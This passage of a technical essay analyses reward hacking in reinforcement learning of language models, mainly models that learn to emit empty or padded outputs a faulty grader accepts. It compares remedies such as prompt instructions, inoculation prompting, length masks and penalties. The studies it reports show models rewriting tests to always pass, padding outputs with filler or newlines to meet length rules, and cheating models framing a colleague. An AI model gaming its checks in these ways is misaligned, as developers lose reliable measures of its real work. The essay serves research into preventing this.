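Two experiments compared instructions directly, but neither involved short outputs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. The model received a file for its solution and a file containing the test, and had to return both. It could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to always pass. The team could check separately whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

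They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model. About 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. After GRPO training with eight completions per prompt, the model cheated in more than 96% of cases. They then tried several remedies, including two instructions at the end of the prompt. The milder one told the model not to modify the test and to use legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one began "IMPORTANT: You MUST NOT modify test.py" and warned that any trick would invalidate the solution.

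| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Stricter instruction | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Lower reward for detected cheating | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed before training | Near zero | About 78% |

The instructions suppressed cheating faster than the lower reward did, so someone who watched only the rate of cheating would have preferred the instructions. But with the stricter instruction, the model ended up solving nothing. The prompt may have contributed, though this is only a guess. It required the model to return edited versions of both files, while the stricter instruction included a warning that changing one of them would void the solution.

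For short outputs, the main lesson is to measure task performance as well as the frequency of stubs, because a strict instruction against short answers could also stop the stubs without producing correct answers. An instruction may not reduce stubs the way it reduced cheating, because rewriting a test is a specific action that a sentence can forbid, whereas a model can end its output after any token.

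In Prime Intellect's experiments, an instruction made the hack spread faster. The models had to write short texts that met rules a program could check, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. A hidden part of the reward went to texts containing the word "silver". The table gives the step at which the hack took off, meaning that more than half of the outputs contained the word and the rate stayed there:

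| System prompt | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

A model that obeyed the ban on metals would never have written "silver". Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely, and that small models respond to the topic of an instruction more reliably than to the "do not". This is plausible, but the figures seem to come from one run per condition. The permission also sped up the hack in one model and apparently prevented it in the other, which suggests the results are noisy. The experiment shows that an instruction can fail, but it is weak evidence that instructions usually backfire.

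If the explanation is right, it applies more to some short outputs than to others. A prompt that forbids a particular stock phrase or label has to mention it, which could make the model more likely to write it. An empty output, however, contains no words to repeat. It therefore seems safer to describe the answer you want than to quote the one you don't want.

In the same experiments, the hack spread faster when the grader enforced requirements that the model could rarely meet. When the text had to pass every check to earn any of the visible reward, the model almost never managed it, and "silver" appeared in half of the outputs after 38 steps. This took 77 steps with seven checks that the model could gradually learn to pass. Prime Intellect then added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The rule made the legitimate reward harder to increase, and the hack was more successful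 than before. A strict, enforced demand for completeness could have the same effect on a model that can't yet write complete answers.

Large projects use instructions as one safeguard among several. Xiaomi's report on its latest models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes telling coding models not to look up existing solutions. Xiaomi also cuts off network access, removes leaked solutions from the training environments, audits completions and gives zero reward to confirmed hacks. *MiMo-V2.6* notes elsewhere that models can ignore requirements that the reward doesn't measure.

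### Permitting the hack during training

A prompt can also ask for the hack instead of forbidding it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removed it afterwards. They hoped the model would learn to misbehave only when asked.

The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed example answers. In one experiment, the examples were programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its result. Models whose training prompts asked for such programs later cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same examples without the request. The wording also mattered. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

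Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation in reinforcement learning by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it could override the test. The model cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but hardly at all once they removed the sentence. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. The share of puzzles solved without cheating fell early in training and then partly recovered.

This shows that a model can limit a hack to prompts that permit it. But if nearly every completion in training is a hack, the model has few honest attempts to learn from. Nobody seems to have tested a prompt that permits empty answers, but it might likewise fill the run with them and leave a model that answers properly afterwards but has learned very little.

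Wichers and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, it might help to sample completions with the ordinary prompt and add the request only when updating the model. The request then wouldn't encourage hacks during sampling.

Other results are mixed, and some concern a different benefit. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with faulty tests, using five runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as by framing a colleague for misconduct. With a prompt that called cheating acceptable, models still cheated but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention that another group found no measurable benefit, and that such prompts can speed up reward hacking.

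*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) says that inoculation prompting only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, citing a benchmark of several interventions. It also notes that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Mismatched prompts and padded answers

A developer who adds an instruction for training has to decide whether to keep it when people use the model. Inoculation shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on one sentence. A model trained with "give a complete answer" in every prompt may give complete answers mainly when the prompt includes that sentence.

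*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work that attributes part of inoculation's effect to the presence of any fixed text in the training prompts. If so, useful habits learned with a fixed instruction could also weaken when it is removed. The effect may be small, since Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour worked much worse as inoculation. Keeping the instruction after training avoids a mismatch with the training prompts, but it then also applies to questions for which "Oslo" is a complete answer.

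Training may also make the model worse at following instructions. If the prompt asks for a complete answer but a stub earns the reward, training reinforces ignoring the prompt. Wichers and colleagues report a loosely related result from inoculation on clean data, where the examples don't show the behaviour that the prompt requests. They found no significant loss on the training tasks. On a general test of instruction following, the model trained on code did as well as before, but the one trained on Reddit replies did worse.

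A model can write a longer answer without doing more of the task. Dong and colleagues tried to stop their model's reasoning from shrinking by subtracting reward for every token below a target of 1,000. Output rose to about 990 tokens, but the model added coherent, useless text and then guessed. Its F1 score was 0.760, compared with 0.749 for the collapsed run and 0.805 before training.

The reward in that experiment favored longer completions, so it pushed the model to pad more strongly than a sentence in the prompt would. If padding doesn't affect the reward, nothing in training specifically preserves it, and the length bias in the original GRPO loss tends to shorten successful answers. But while the padding lasts, every completion takes longer to generate, even in runs that would never have collapsed.

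## What does a minimum-length mask do?

"Minimum-length mask" can refer to two methods. A generation floor prevents the model from ending its output before a set number of tokens. A loss mask lets the model generate short completions but excludes them from the training update. Either method can keep training from directly reinforcing short completions, but neither penalizes them, so neither teaches the model to avoid them. Most of the published evidence on masks concerns completions that are too long.

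### Blocking the end of the output

A generation floor works inside the sampler. With a floor of 20 tokens, the software does the following at each of the first 20 positions:

1. Take the model's probabilities for all tokens.
2. Set the probability of the EOS token to zero.
3. Scale up the other probabilities so that they sum to one again.
4. Draw a token.

From position 21 on, the model can stop as usual. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer has no dedicated setting for a minimum length, but its `generation_kwargs` option passes extra settings to the text generator. The setting is called `min_new_tokens` in the Transformers library and `min_tokens` in vLLM, a faster generation engine.

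In the earlier example of eight completions, seven honest attempts failed and the grader wrongly gave a stub a reward of 1. With a 20-token minimum, the eighth completion can't stop that early. If the grader errs only on empty or nearly empty text, the longer completion earns 0 like the others, so the group gives no signal and the collapse can't start. But if the grader also accepts 20 tokens of filler, the filler gets the same advantage the stub had, +2.65. The original GRPO loss divides this by length, which gives about 0.13 per token, still more than a hundred times the weight on each token of a 400-token honest attempt.

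Filler is harder to repeat than an empty output, but stock phrases, like the openings that Zhao's judge accepted, are easier to repeat than other filler.

A floor also creates a mismatch between sampling and training. Suppose the model gives EOS a probability of 0.9 at the first position and the word "The" a probability of 0.01. With EOS blocked, the sampler draws "The" with probability 0.1, ten times as often as it would without the floor. The training software normally doesn't account for the floor, so it updates the model on text that the model would rarely have written by itself.

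Hugging Face's trainer corrects for such mismatches by default when vLLM generates the text. It weights each completion by the probability the training software computes, divided by the probability the sampler recorded. If the sampler records its probabilities after blocking EOS, each blocked position multiplies this weight by 1 − q, where q is the model's probability of EOS there. If q is 0.2 at 20 positions in a row, the weight is 0.8^20, or about 0.01, so the filler contributes almost nothing to the update.

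On average, the correction turns the minimum-length mask into a loss mask. Longer completions count as much as they would have without the minimum, and short ones are missing. The developer then gains nothing from generating the extra tokens. If the sampler records its probabilities before applying the minimum-length mask, the correction doesn't account for it, and the filler keeps its full weight.

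A minimum-length mask does little to lower the model's own probability of stopping early. With the mask, every completion starts with a token other than EOS. Reinforcing that token makes EOS less likely at that position, and discouraging it makes EOS more likely. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so these effects roughly cancel if the loss weights all tokens equally. A model that often gave empty answers before training may therefore give them again when someone uses it without the mask.

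The trainer logs the average length of completions that ended by themselves. If that average settles just above the minimum length, the mask is probably only delaying the stop.

### Leaving short completions out of the update

A loss mask acts after generation, so the model can still write a stub. After the grader scores the completions and the software computes the advantages, the software multiplies each completion's part of the loss by 0 if the completion is shorter than the threshold and by 1 otherwise. Hugging Face's trainer has such a mask only for completions that hit the maximum length (`mask_truncated_completions`, off by default), so a developer who wants one for short completions has to write it.

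The stub gets no update, but it matters whether its reward still counts towards the group's mean and standard deviation. The table shows the advantages of the seven honest attempts in both cases.

| Honest attempts that succeed (of 7) | Stub's reward counts: success / failure | Stub's reward left out: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / −0.38 | – / 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.45 / −0.41 |
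| 3 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.15 / −0.87 |
| 6 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.41 / −2.45 |

On the hard problem, no honest attempt succeeds. If the stub's reward still counts toward the group mean, training pushes each of the seven honest attempts down by 0.38 and leaves the stub alone. If the software also excludes the stub from the mean, the seven remaining rewards are equal and the group gives no training signal.

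Pushing down the probability of honest attempts also pushes up the stub's probability indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and some of what the honest attempts lose goes to the stub. If the loss weights all tokens equally, this indirect push averages roughly the push the stub would have received without the mask, multiplied by the stub's frequency. The mask therefore removes about 99% of the push when 1% of completions are stubs, but only half when half of them are.

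The worst case is the earlier group of seven stubs and one failed honest attempt. If the stubs' rewards still count when advantages are computed, the group's only update comes from the failed attempt, which has an advantage of −2.65.

Leaving the stub out of the mean avoids all this, so it is the better version of the mask. But the mask still doesn't directly make stubs rarer. If 4% of completions were empty at the start, about 4% may still be empty at the end, unless training on the longer answers changes the rate. To make stubs rarer, training has to give them a negative advantage, through a penalty or a lower reward.

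A mask is also a poor way to rescue a collapsed run. If 99% of completions are stubs, it discards 99% of the data. Masking the whole loss also removes the KL penalty on those completions, so a group of eight stubs has no effect on the model.

### The dispute over masking long completions

Masks for long completions are more common, and practitioners disagree about them. Training runs cap the length of a completion, and an answer that hits the cap usually earns 0 because it never reaches a result. DAPO, the GRPO variant that ByteDance published in 2025, includes an option to leave such completions out of the update, called overlong filtering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the rule as

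m_i = 1 if completion i contains the EOS token, otherwise 0

The argument for the filter is that a cut-off answer gives a misleading signal. If the cap is 8,000 tokens and a correct solution would have taken 8,200, training without the filter discourages 8,000 tokens of sound work.

This formula divides the loss by the number of unmasked tokens. If four answers finish at 1,000 tokens each and four reach the 8,000-token cap, masking the capped answers reduces the divisor from 36,000 to 4,000, so each remaining token counts nine times as much.

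In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the practitioner kalomaze objects that the filter makes training differ from use, where nobody filters out long answers, and that training should therefore cover them too. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, so the filter may also remove the hardest problems from training. And because masking "is the absence of pressure", in kalomaze's words, it doesn't discourage long answers.

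DAPO also has a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the cap. According to the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlaps with this penalty. kalomaze replies that the two do different things, since only the penalty trains the model to finish sooner. The best argument for using both is that the penalty makes long answers so rare that the filter stops mattering, but many people who copy DAPO leave the penalty out.

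The practical evidence for this objection is weaker. It comes from Open-R1, an open project to train reasoning models, whose developers called the filter essential for stability. They later found that rewards kept rising while benchmark scores fell. They suspected a mismatch between training and testing, or in the difficulty of the problems, and reported that a larger batch of prompts stopped the decline. kalomaze suspects that the filter caused the decline and doubts that the larger batch did more than delay it in some of the runs, but concedes that there are too many other possible causes.

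Later experiments suggest that each side is partly right. *EasyPPO* (2026) tested the filter with PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, the critic, instead of with a group's mean. Without the filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When the filter removed cut-off answers from the training of both networks, finished answers received higher rewards, but nearly all answers eventually hit the length cap. The most stable setup, which also had the highest overall score, removed cut-off answers only from the model's updates and trained the critic on all answers.

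This result depends on which answers the critic is trained on. If it is trained only on finished answers, it predicts their average reward, so their average advantage is about zero and training does not favour finishing. If it is trained on all answers, it predicts a lower reward, because cut-off answers usually fail. Finished answers then score above that prediction on average, so training makes finishing more likely.

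The same logic works against a mask for short completions. Keeping a cut-off answer in the comparison helps the answers that finish, because it usually gets a lower reward than they do, but a stub that exploits the grader gets a higher reward and so hurts the genuine attempts. DAPO computes the advantages before it applies the mask, which kalomaze counts as a second distortion. A developer who copies this order for short completions gets the worse of the two versions above.

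*Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, a 2026 study of coding models, found that masking only a set share of eligible cut-off answers was more stable and reached higher final performance than no masking or complete masking. Cut-off answers were eligible if they weren't marked incorrect and didn't end in repetition (the last 128 tokens had to differ from the 128 before them). Heavier masking brought the first peak in performance sooner, but the peak was lower, and with complete masking performance then dropped quickly. Heavier masking also made outputs longer and less varied. Masking 30% of the eligible answers made length grow about as fast as masking all of them.

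The argument about misleading signals doesn't apply to stubs. Ignoring a cut-off answer makes some sense because nobody knows what reward it would have earned if the model had been able to finish it. But a stub is finished, and a reader can see that it doesn't attempt the task. If the grader gives it a 1, the developer knows the reward is too high. The objection that a mask puts no pressure on the model is therefore stronger for short completions than for long ones.

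### A length floor that was neither device

One run that did collapse into short answers recovered its length after its developers added a "length floor". In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the evidence. The reward combined several scores, most of them from a second model that checked whether a completion agreed with a reference answer. The team had generated these reference answers from the same evidence, but without a user pressing for a particular view.

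In the first GRPO version, the average completion fell below 60 tokens by step 400. The model was writing non-committal answers, and its KL divergence from the reference model jumped to 0.74. In later versions with the minimum-length mask, both length and KL divergence stayed stable. The final Llama-3.1 8B version averaged about 271 tokens per completion.

The floor was a zero-reward rule that set the reward to zero for any completion under 60 words. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the collapse to short completions all earning about the same low reward, which left GRPO with nothing to compare. They say the floor ensures a spread of rewards within each group. It can't guarantee this, because they sampled four completions per prompt, and all four would earn zero if they were under 60 words.

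It is also hard to tell how much the floor contributed. The final setup began with supervised training on the reference answers and used a high KL coefficient of 0.2. Mohsin and colleagues link the jump to 0.74 with the missing floor in one passage and with a lower KL coefficient in another. They don't report testing the final setup without the floor. When they removed the supervised training, their measure of how much pressure changed the model's answers rose from 0.031 to 0.118, so that step clearly mattered. An intermediate version with the floor was also stable, which is some evidence that the floor helped. But its KL divergence stayed close to zero, so a stronger KL penalty may have helped there too.

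The threshold was high for this task. The two reference answers the paper prints as an example, at 44 and 43 words, would both have scored zero under it. They are also roughly as long as the first version's average answer of just under 60 tokens, so length alone doesn't show that this version had collapsed. The vague answers and the jump in KL divergence are better evidence.

### Masks in runs that grew too long

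The best evidence that a loss mask can reverse a collapse comes from on-policy distillation, where a teacher model supplies the reward. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition problems reached the 8,192-token limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's answers reached the limit.

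The cause was visible before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the student's initial answers by the teacher's score, the top tenth contained more overlong and repetitive answers than the rest, and hardly any correct ones. The overlong and repetitive answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

The team then masked the loss on answers that reached the limit. The masked run looked much like the original early in training, but as the bad answers accumulated, it recovered while the original collapsed. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of competition problems for three teachers. The untrained student scored 1.44%.

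| Teacher | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.16% | 13.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.41% | 10.92% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.49% | 13.07% |

With the 8B teacher, accuracy fell on two of the four sets, by one and two answers out of 120. Supervised training before distillation worked better than the mask. That run never developed the problem and reached 16.38%, but it also started from a stronger student.

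With the 4B teacher, only about 10% of the sampled answers still contributed to the loss after masking, but the student improved. The masked answers still counted in the normalisation of the advantages but had no other effect, not even through the KL penalty. A possible explanation for the improvement is that a teacher scores every token, so even a few finished answers provide detailed feedback on how to write more of them. A GRPO run with a single score per answer gets much less feedback when 90% of its completions are masked. The result shows that removing a hack from the update can be enough for recovery in some runs, but it doesn't show that the same would work for stubs.

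Masking failed in another case where outputs grew too long. *Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (ironbar, 2025), a practitioner's log, describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that solve visual puzzles. After about 5,000 steps, outputs began to fill the entire 1,024-token limit, although a typical solution needed about 400. Training collapsed with or without a mask on the cut-off outputs. A stronger KL penalty delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Some combinations of settings avoided it, but with those the reward stopped improving.

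A narrower mask, which removes only the loss on the final EOS token, didn't work either. In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that tended to write longer answers. Where the student would normally end its answer, it gave EOS a median probability of 0.991 and the teacher gave it 0.002, so distillation taught the student not to stop.

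In a test with 16 updates, the student's median probability of EOS at these points fell to 0.32 after eight updates without the mask and to 0.74 with it. After 16 updates, it was close to zero in both cases. Of 64 test answers, 3 reached the limit before training, compared with 43 after training without the mask and 34 after training with it.

The team also tried longer runs with fresh completions at every step. The table shows how many of 128 test answers hit the limit of 4,096 tokens:

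| Learning rate | Loss on the final EOS token | Step 25 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4 | 4 |
| 0.000001 | Kept | 31 | Run stopped |
| 0.000001 | Masked | 31 | Run stopped |
| 0.0000003 | Kept | 6 | 11 |
| 0.0000003 | Masked | 9 | 14 |

At the higher learning rate, both runs had collapsed by step 25 under the team's rule, which stopped a run once more than 12 answers hit the limit. Accuracy had not yet suffered. The student solved 62 problems before training, 61 after training without the mask, and 64 after training with it. The team ran each setup only once, so the small differences at the lower learning rate mean little.

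Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss on the other tokens was enough to cause the failure. In many of the overlong answers, the student kept correcting itself and starting again. Training had changed the text leading up to the end, so the student seldom reached a point where it would stop. When the team added a term that rewarded EOS at the end of finished answers, no answers hit the limit at step 25, but 27 did by step 50.

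Masking only the EOS token in short completions would also have a limited effect. If the completion is an empty string, EOS is its only token, so masking it masks the whole completion. If the completion is a stock opening, training would still reinforce that opening.

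## What does zero reward for short outputs do?

A loss mask ignores a short completion, whereas a zero-reward rule changes its grade. The grader scores every completion as before, and the software then sets the reward to 0 if the completion has fewer than L tokens:

R′ = R if the completion has at least L tokens, otherwise 0

Giving zero reward to outputs shorter than L stops training from favouring stubs below that length. But GRPO compares completions within a group, and on a hard problem the genuine attempts also earn 0, so the rule doesn't necessarily make stubs rarer. Some developers have therefore used a negative reward, a penalty that grows as the output gets shorter, or a penalty only for short answers that are also wrong. A model can get around most of these rules by adding filler.

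### The EOS trick

Overriding a grader with a fixed score goes back to early reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. OpenAI used this method in 2020 to train models to summarise Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this work and described the "EOS trick", which gives a summary without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token −1 instead of the reward model's score.

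The reward model outputs a score at every token, but it is trained only on the score at the EOS token, so the others are meaningless. They are also nearly always negative. During reinforcement learning, the software samples 48 tokens for every summary and cuts the text at the first EOS token. If there is no EOS token, there is no valid score, and the software uses −1. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did this because the summaries from its released model always ended properly, and because a 2019 paper describes a similar procedure.

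The trick discourages outputs that run too long by giving −1 to any summary that is still unfinished after 48 tokens. It doesn't discourage empty summaries, which contain an EOS token and so get an ordinary score. *Ring-Zero* later used a related rule because its model kept adding garbage after its answers. The model earned the format reward only if it wrote the EOS token after the closing answer tag, which stopped its outputs from getting longer.

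A fixed score is only a penalty if other outputs score higher. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the model's summary before reinforcement learning scored −3.42 and the reference summary scored −1.66, so an unfinished summary with a fixed score of −1 would have scored higher than both. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary of the same post scored 2.87, so −1 would have been a penalty. The team had shifted the scores so that reference summaries averaged 0, which puts −1 below the average reference but not below every finished summary.

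### Zero or minus one

On the hard problem from the earlier example, seven real attempts fail and the grader wrongly gives the stub a 1. A zero-reward rule changes that 1 to a 0, so all eight completions score 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the rule gives the stub −1 instead, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is again 0.331. The stub's advantage is (−1 + 0.125) / 0.331, or about −2.65, and each failed attempt gets about +0.38.

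The table shows how this changes when some of the honest attempts succeed:

| Honest attempts that succeed (of 7) | Stub, no patch | Stub set to 0 | Stub set to −1 | Honest failure when the stub gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.38 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −0.77 | −1.89 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +0.38 | −1.73 | −2.33 | −0.90 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 | – |

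A reward of zero pushes the model away from stubs only if another completion in the group earns something. The push is strongest on easy problems, where stubs gained little without the patch, and absent on the hardest ones, where they gained the most. A model that can't yet solve any of its problems will therefore keep writing stubs about as often as before. The rule discourages stubs more than a loss mask that leaves them out of the mean, but not on problems the model can't solve.

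A reward of −1 discourages stubs on every problem, but when no attempt succeeds, it also reinforces seven wrong answers because they are long enough to avoid the penalty. In the original GRPO loss, this reinforcement is tiny for each token of a long attempt, and the length bias that used to amplify the stub's gain now makes its penalty larger.

When all the other rewards in a group of eight are equal, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Penalties of −0.01 and −100 both normalize to an advantage of −2.65. But in a mixed group, a large penalty can shrink the difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose three attempts succeed, four fail, and the eighth is a stub that gets −10. The successes then get an advantage of +0.54 and the failures +0.25, so training reinforces both. If the stub gets −1 instead, the failures get −0.38, so training discourages them.

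A negative reward can also help a run that has partly collapsed. In a group of seven stubs and one genuine but failed attempt, a zero-reward rule gives every completion 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the stubs get −1 instead, the failed attempt has an advantage of +2.65, so the model can return to longer answers before it solves any problems. Neither rule helps in a group that contains only stubs.

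Even zero can be too high if ordinary failures receive negative rewards. In the research-forecasting run, a wrong prediction lost 3 points. If a developer had set the reward for short outputs to 0, a stub among seven wrong predictions would have had the best reward in the group and an advantage of +2.65. The medical coding model likewise avoided negative rewards by learning to stop immediately. The replacement score therefore has to be no higher than the reward for an ordinary failed attempt.

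### Padding up to the threshold

The easiest way around a minimum length is to pad the same stub with filler. With a threshold of 20 tokens, a five-token stock opening needs 15 more. As with a generation floor, padding works if the grader also accepts the padded version. A negative reward for short outputs doesn't prevent this, because the padded stub is no longer short.

Still, a zero-reward rule probably leads to padding more slowly than a floor, which forces filler from the first step. Under the zero-reward rule, the model can still stop early, and training can reinforce a padded stub only after the model happens to write one. That may take a while if the original stub was an empty string, but it may happen almost at once if the stub was a stock opening, since models often follow an opening with another sentence.

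Han and colleagues give a simple condition for how GRPO changes length if every token of a completion has the same advantage: it lengthens outputs if correct completions are longer on average than incorrect ones, and shortens them if the reverse is true. With a faulty grader, "correct" has to mean "accepted". Suppose three of seven 400-token attempts succeed and the eighth completion is short:

| Eighth completion | Average length, accepted | Average length, rejected | Effect on length |
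|---|---|---|---|
| One-token stub, no patch | 300 | 400 | Shorter |
| One-token stub, set to 0 | 400 | 320 | Longer |
| Padded 20-token stub, accepted | 305 | 400 | Shorter |

The rule first pushes length up. If padded stubs then spread, length falls again until most completions sit just above the threshold.

The forecasting model that repeated sentences to reach a 600-character minimum is one example of such padding. Penalizing long outputs can fail in a similar way. *MaskSearch* (2025) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. One reward measured how much of the correct answer's text appeared in the response, and the model added large amounts of irrelevant information. A length penalty made the answers considerably shorter, but the model then used the remaining space to list several possible answers. A reward from a judge model worked better than either version of that reward,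 although a model also evaluated the results.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the reward penalized longer wrong answers less than shorter ones. With enough training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model padded its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The reward pushed length up more strongly when accuracy was low, which makes sense because a model that keeps getting the answer wrong can increase its reward only by writing more.

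The team added a penalty for repeated sequences of tokens. It worked better when applied to the repeated tokens themselves than when deducted from the reward for the whole completion. In GRPO, deducting it from the whole completion's reward also discourages the useful parts of a repetitive answer.

### Runs of newlines in Chart-RVR

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 3 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. Each model had to name the chart type, reconstruct its data as a table, reason in steps and then answer. The reward included one point for a completion between 150 and 400 tokens long, whether or not the answer was right.

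In some runs, the model padded its outputs with newline characters or repeated the same reasoning step. Sinha and colleagues often saw this in smaller models that didn't reliably write out their reasoning and suddenly had an incentive to write much more. The padding usually began early in training and could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered.

Chart-RVR's length reward was easier to exploit than a zero-reward rule. A completion could earn the length point by adding newlines, even if everything else in it was wrong. A zero-reward rule gives no reward for length, so adding newlines helps only if the grader accepts the padded answer.

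The team made two changes. First, it gave half a point from 100 tokens and the full point above 150, so that the model would lengthen its reasoning gradually. Suppose a group contains three wrong answers of 80 tokens and one of 110. With a single threshold at 150, none of them gets the length point. With the stepped reward, the 110-token answer gets 0.5, which gives it an advantage of +1.73 under standard GRPO. Chart-RVR's formula never divides by less than 1, so it gives an advantage of only +0.375.

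The second change was to give zero reward if more than five newlines appeared in a row. This stops the model from padding its output with newlines, but not from repeating reasoning steps, which it was already doing. Other parts of the reward may have reduced repetition more, especially one that compared the model's reasoning steps with reference steps.

Sinha and colleagues don't report a run without the stepped reward or the newline check, so their effects are unknown. They did test larger groups of rewards. These are the accuracies on four of their six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

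| Training | ChartQA | ChartFC | EvoChart | ChartBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 69.2% | 29.6% | 51.2% |
| Rewards for accuracy, format and length | 76.7% | 58.6% | 38.9% | 48.1% |
| The same plus chart type and data table | 81.8% | 63.9% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| The same plus similarity to reference reasoning | 84.6% | 77.6% | 53.4% | 68.3% |

With only the first three rewards, the model became worse on two of the six benchmarks. The large gains came from rewards that checked what the model had written. A later version of the work, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026), kept the 150–400 token range but also didn't test the length reward separately.

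### Penalties that reduce the reward

A zero-reward rule replaces the grader's score, so it works no matter how much the grader overrated a short output. Many projects instead subtract a penalty from the score, but if the penalty is too small, a short output can still get too much reward.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to imitate users, subtracts a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The software divides the response's length by the length of the real user's response to get a ratio r. If r falls below a minimum r_min, the penalty is

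λ × (r_min − r) / r_min

where λ is 0.45 or 0.40, depending on the type of data. (A similar term covers responses that are too long.) If r_min were 0.5, for instance, and the real response had 200 tokens, a 50-token response would lose half of λ, and an empty one would lose all of it. Because the minimum depends on the real response, a one-word answer loses nothing when the user also wrote one word.

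In a group of short outputs, a graded penalty like this favours the longest, so the model can learn to write more even before any response reaches the minimum length. But each token of filler reduces the penalty, so the model can also learn to pad in small steps. The penalty for a short response is at most 0.45, so if a faulty grader gave an empty response a 1, the response would keep at least 0.55. If the other seven completions in its group had 0, its advantage would still be +2.65.

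*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed deduction for missing reasoning. It trains agents, models that can call tools such as web search, to avoid unsafe actions. A checklist gives each attempt a score between −1 and 1. The team worried that a model might leave out its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfy the safety criteria, so they subtract 0.6 if the reasoning in the final response is empty. An attempt that doesn't finish within the token limit gets −0.5, whatever the checklist would have given it. This rule is close to the original EOS trick.

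An agent that meets a weighted share p of the criteria gets a checklist score of 2p − 1, so the 0.6 deduction offsets a 30-percentage-point increase in p. The deduction therefore discourages skipping the reasoning only when doing so raises p by less than that. For example, an agent that meets all the criteria without reasoning scores 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 scored by an agent that reasons but meets only 65%.

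The two penalties can also conflict. An agent that gives no reasoning and meets half the criteria scores −0.6, slightly less than if it had never finished. Such cases may be rare, but a developer who combines several fixed penalties should check that the resulting scores rank outcomes as intended.

Training with RUBAS lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a tool-use test fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The main ablations removed parts of the checklist or changed their weights, but none removed the deduction for empty reasoning, so the deduction's contribution is unclear.

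One comparison shows that the −0.5 for unfinished attempts isn't enough to prevent degeneration. Loye and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, with the same −0.5 but with a safety classifier in place of the checklist. In all three runs, each with a different random seed, the model mostly repeated text or failed to call tools. With the full RUBAS reward, it scored 71.0% on the tool-use test. The checklist, the deduction for empty reasoning or both could explain the difference.

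### Penalising only wrong short answers

If a short answer is correct, there may be no reason to penalise it. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, use a penalty that applies only to wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct to answer questions about images, including mathematics problems, and noticed that responses kept getting shorter and were often incomplete. Their rule finds the shortest correct response in each group and penalises every wrong response that is shorter:

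penalty = min(length of shortest correct response − length of wrong response, P_max)

Suppose the shortest correct response has 300 tokens. A wrong response of 350 tokens loses nothing, while one of 50 tokens is 250 tokens too short and loses 250 or P_max, whichever is smaller. The penalty is counted in tokens, but the reward for a correct answer is typically 1. If P_max is also around 1, a wrong response that is one token too short loses about as much as an empty one, so the penalty hardly varies with how short the response is.

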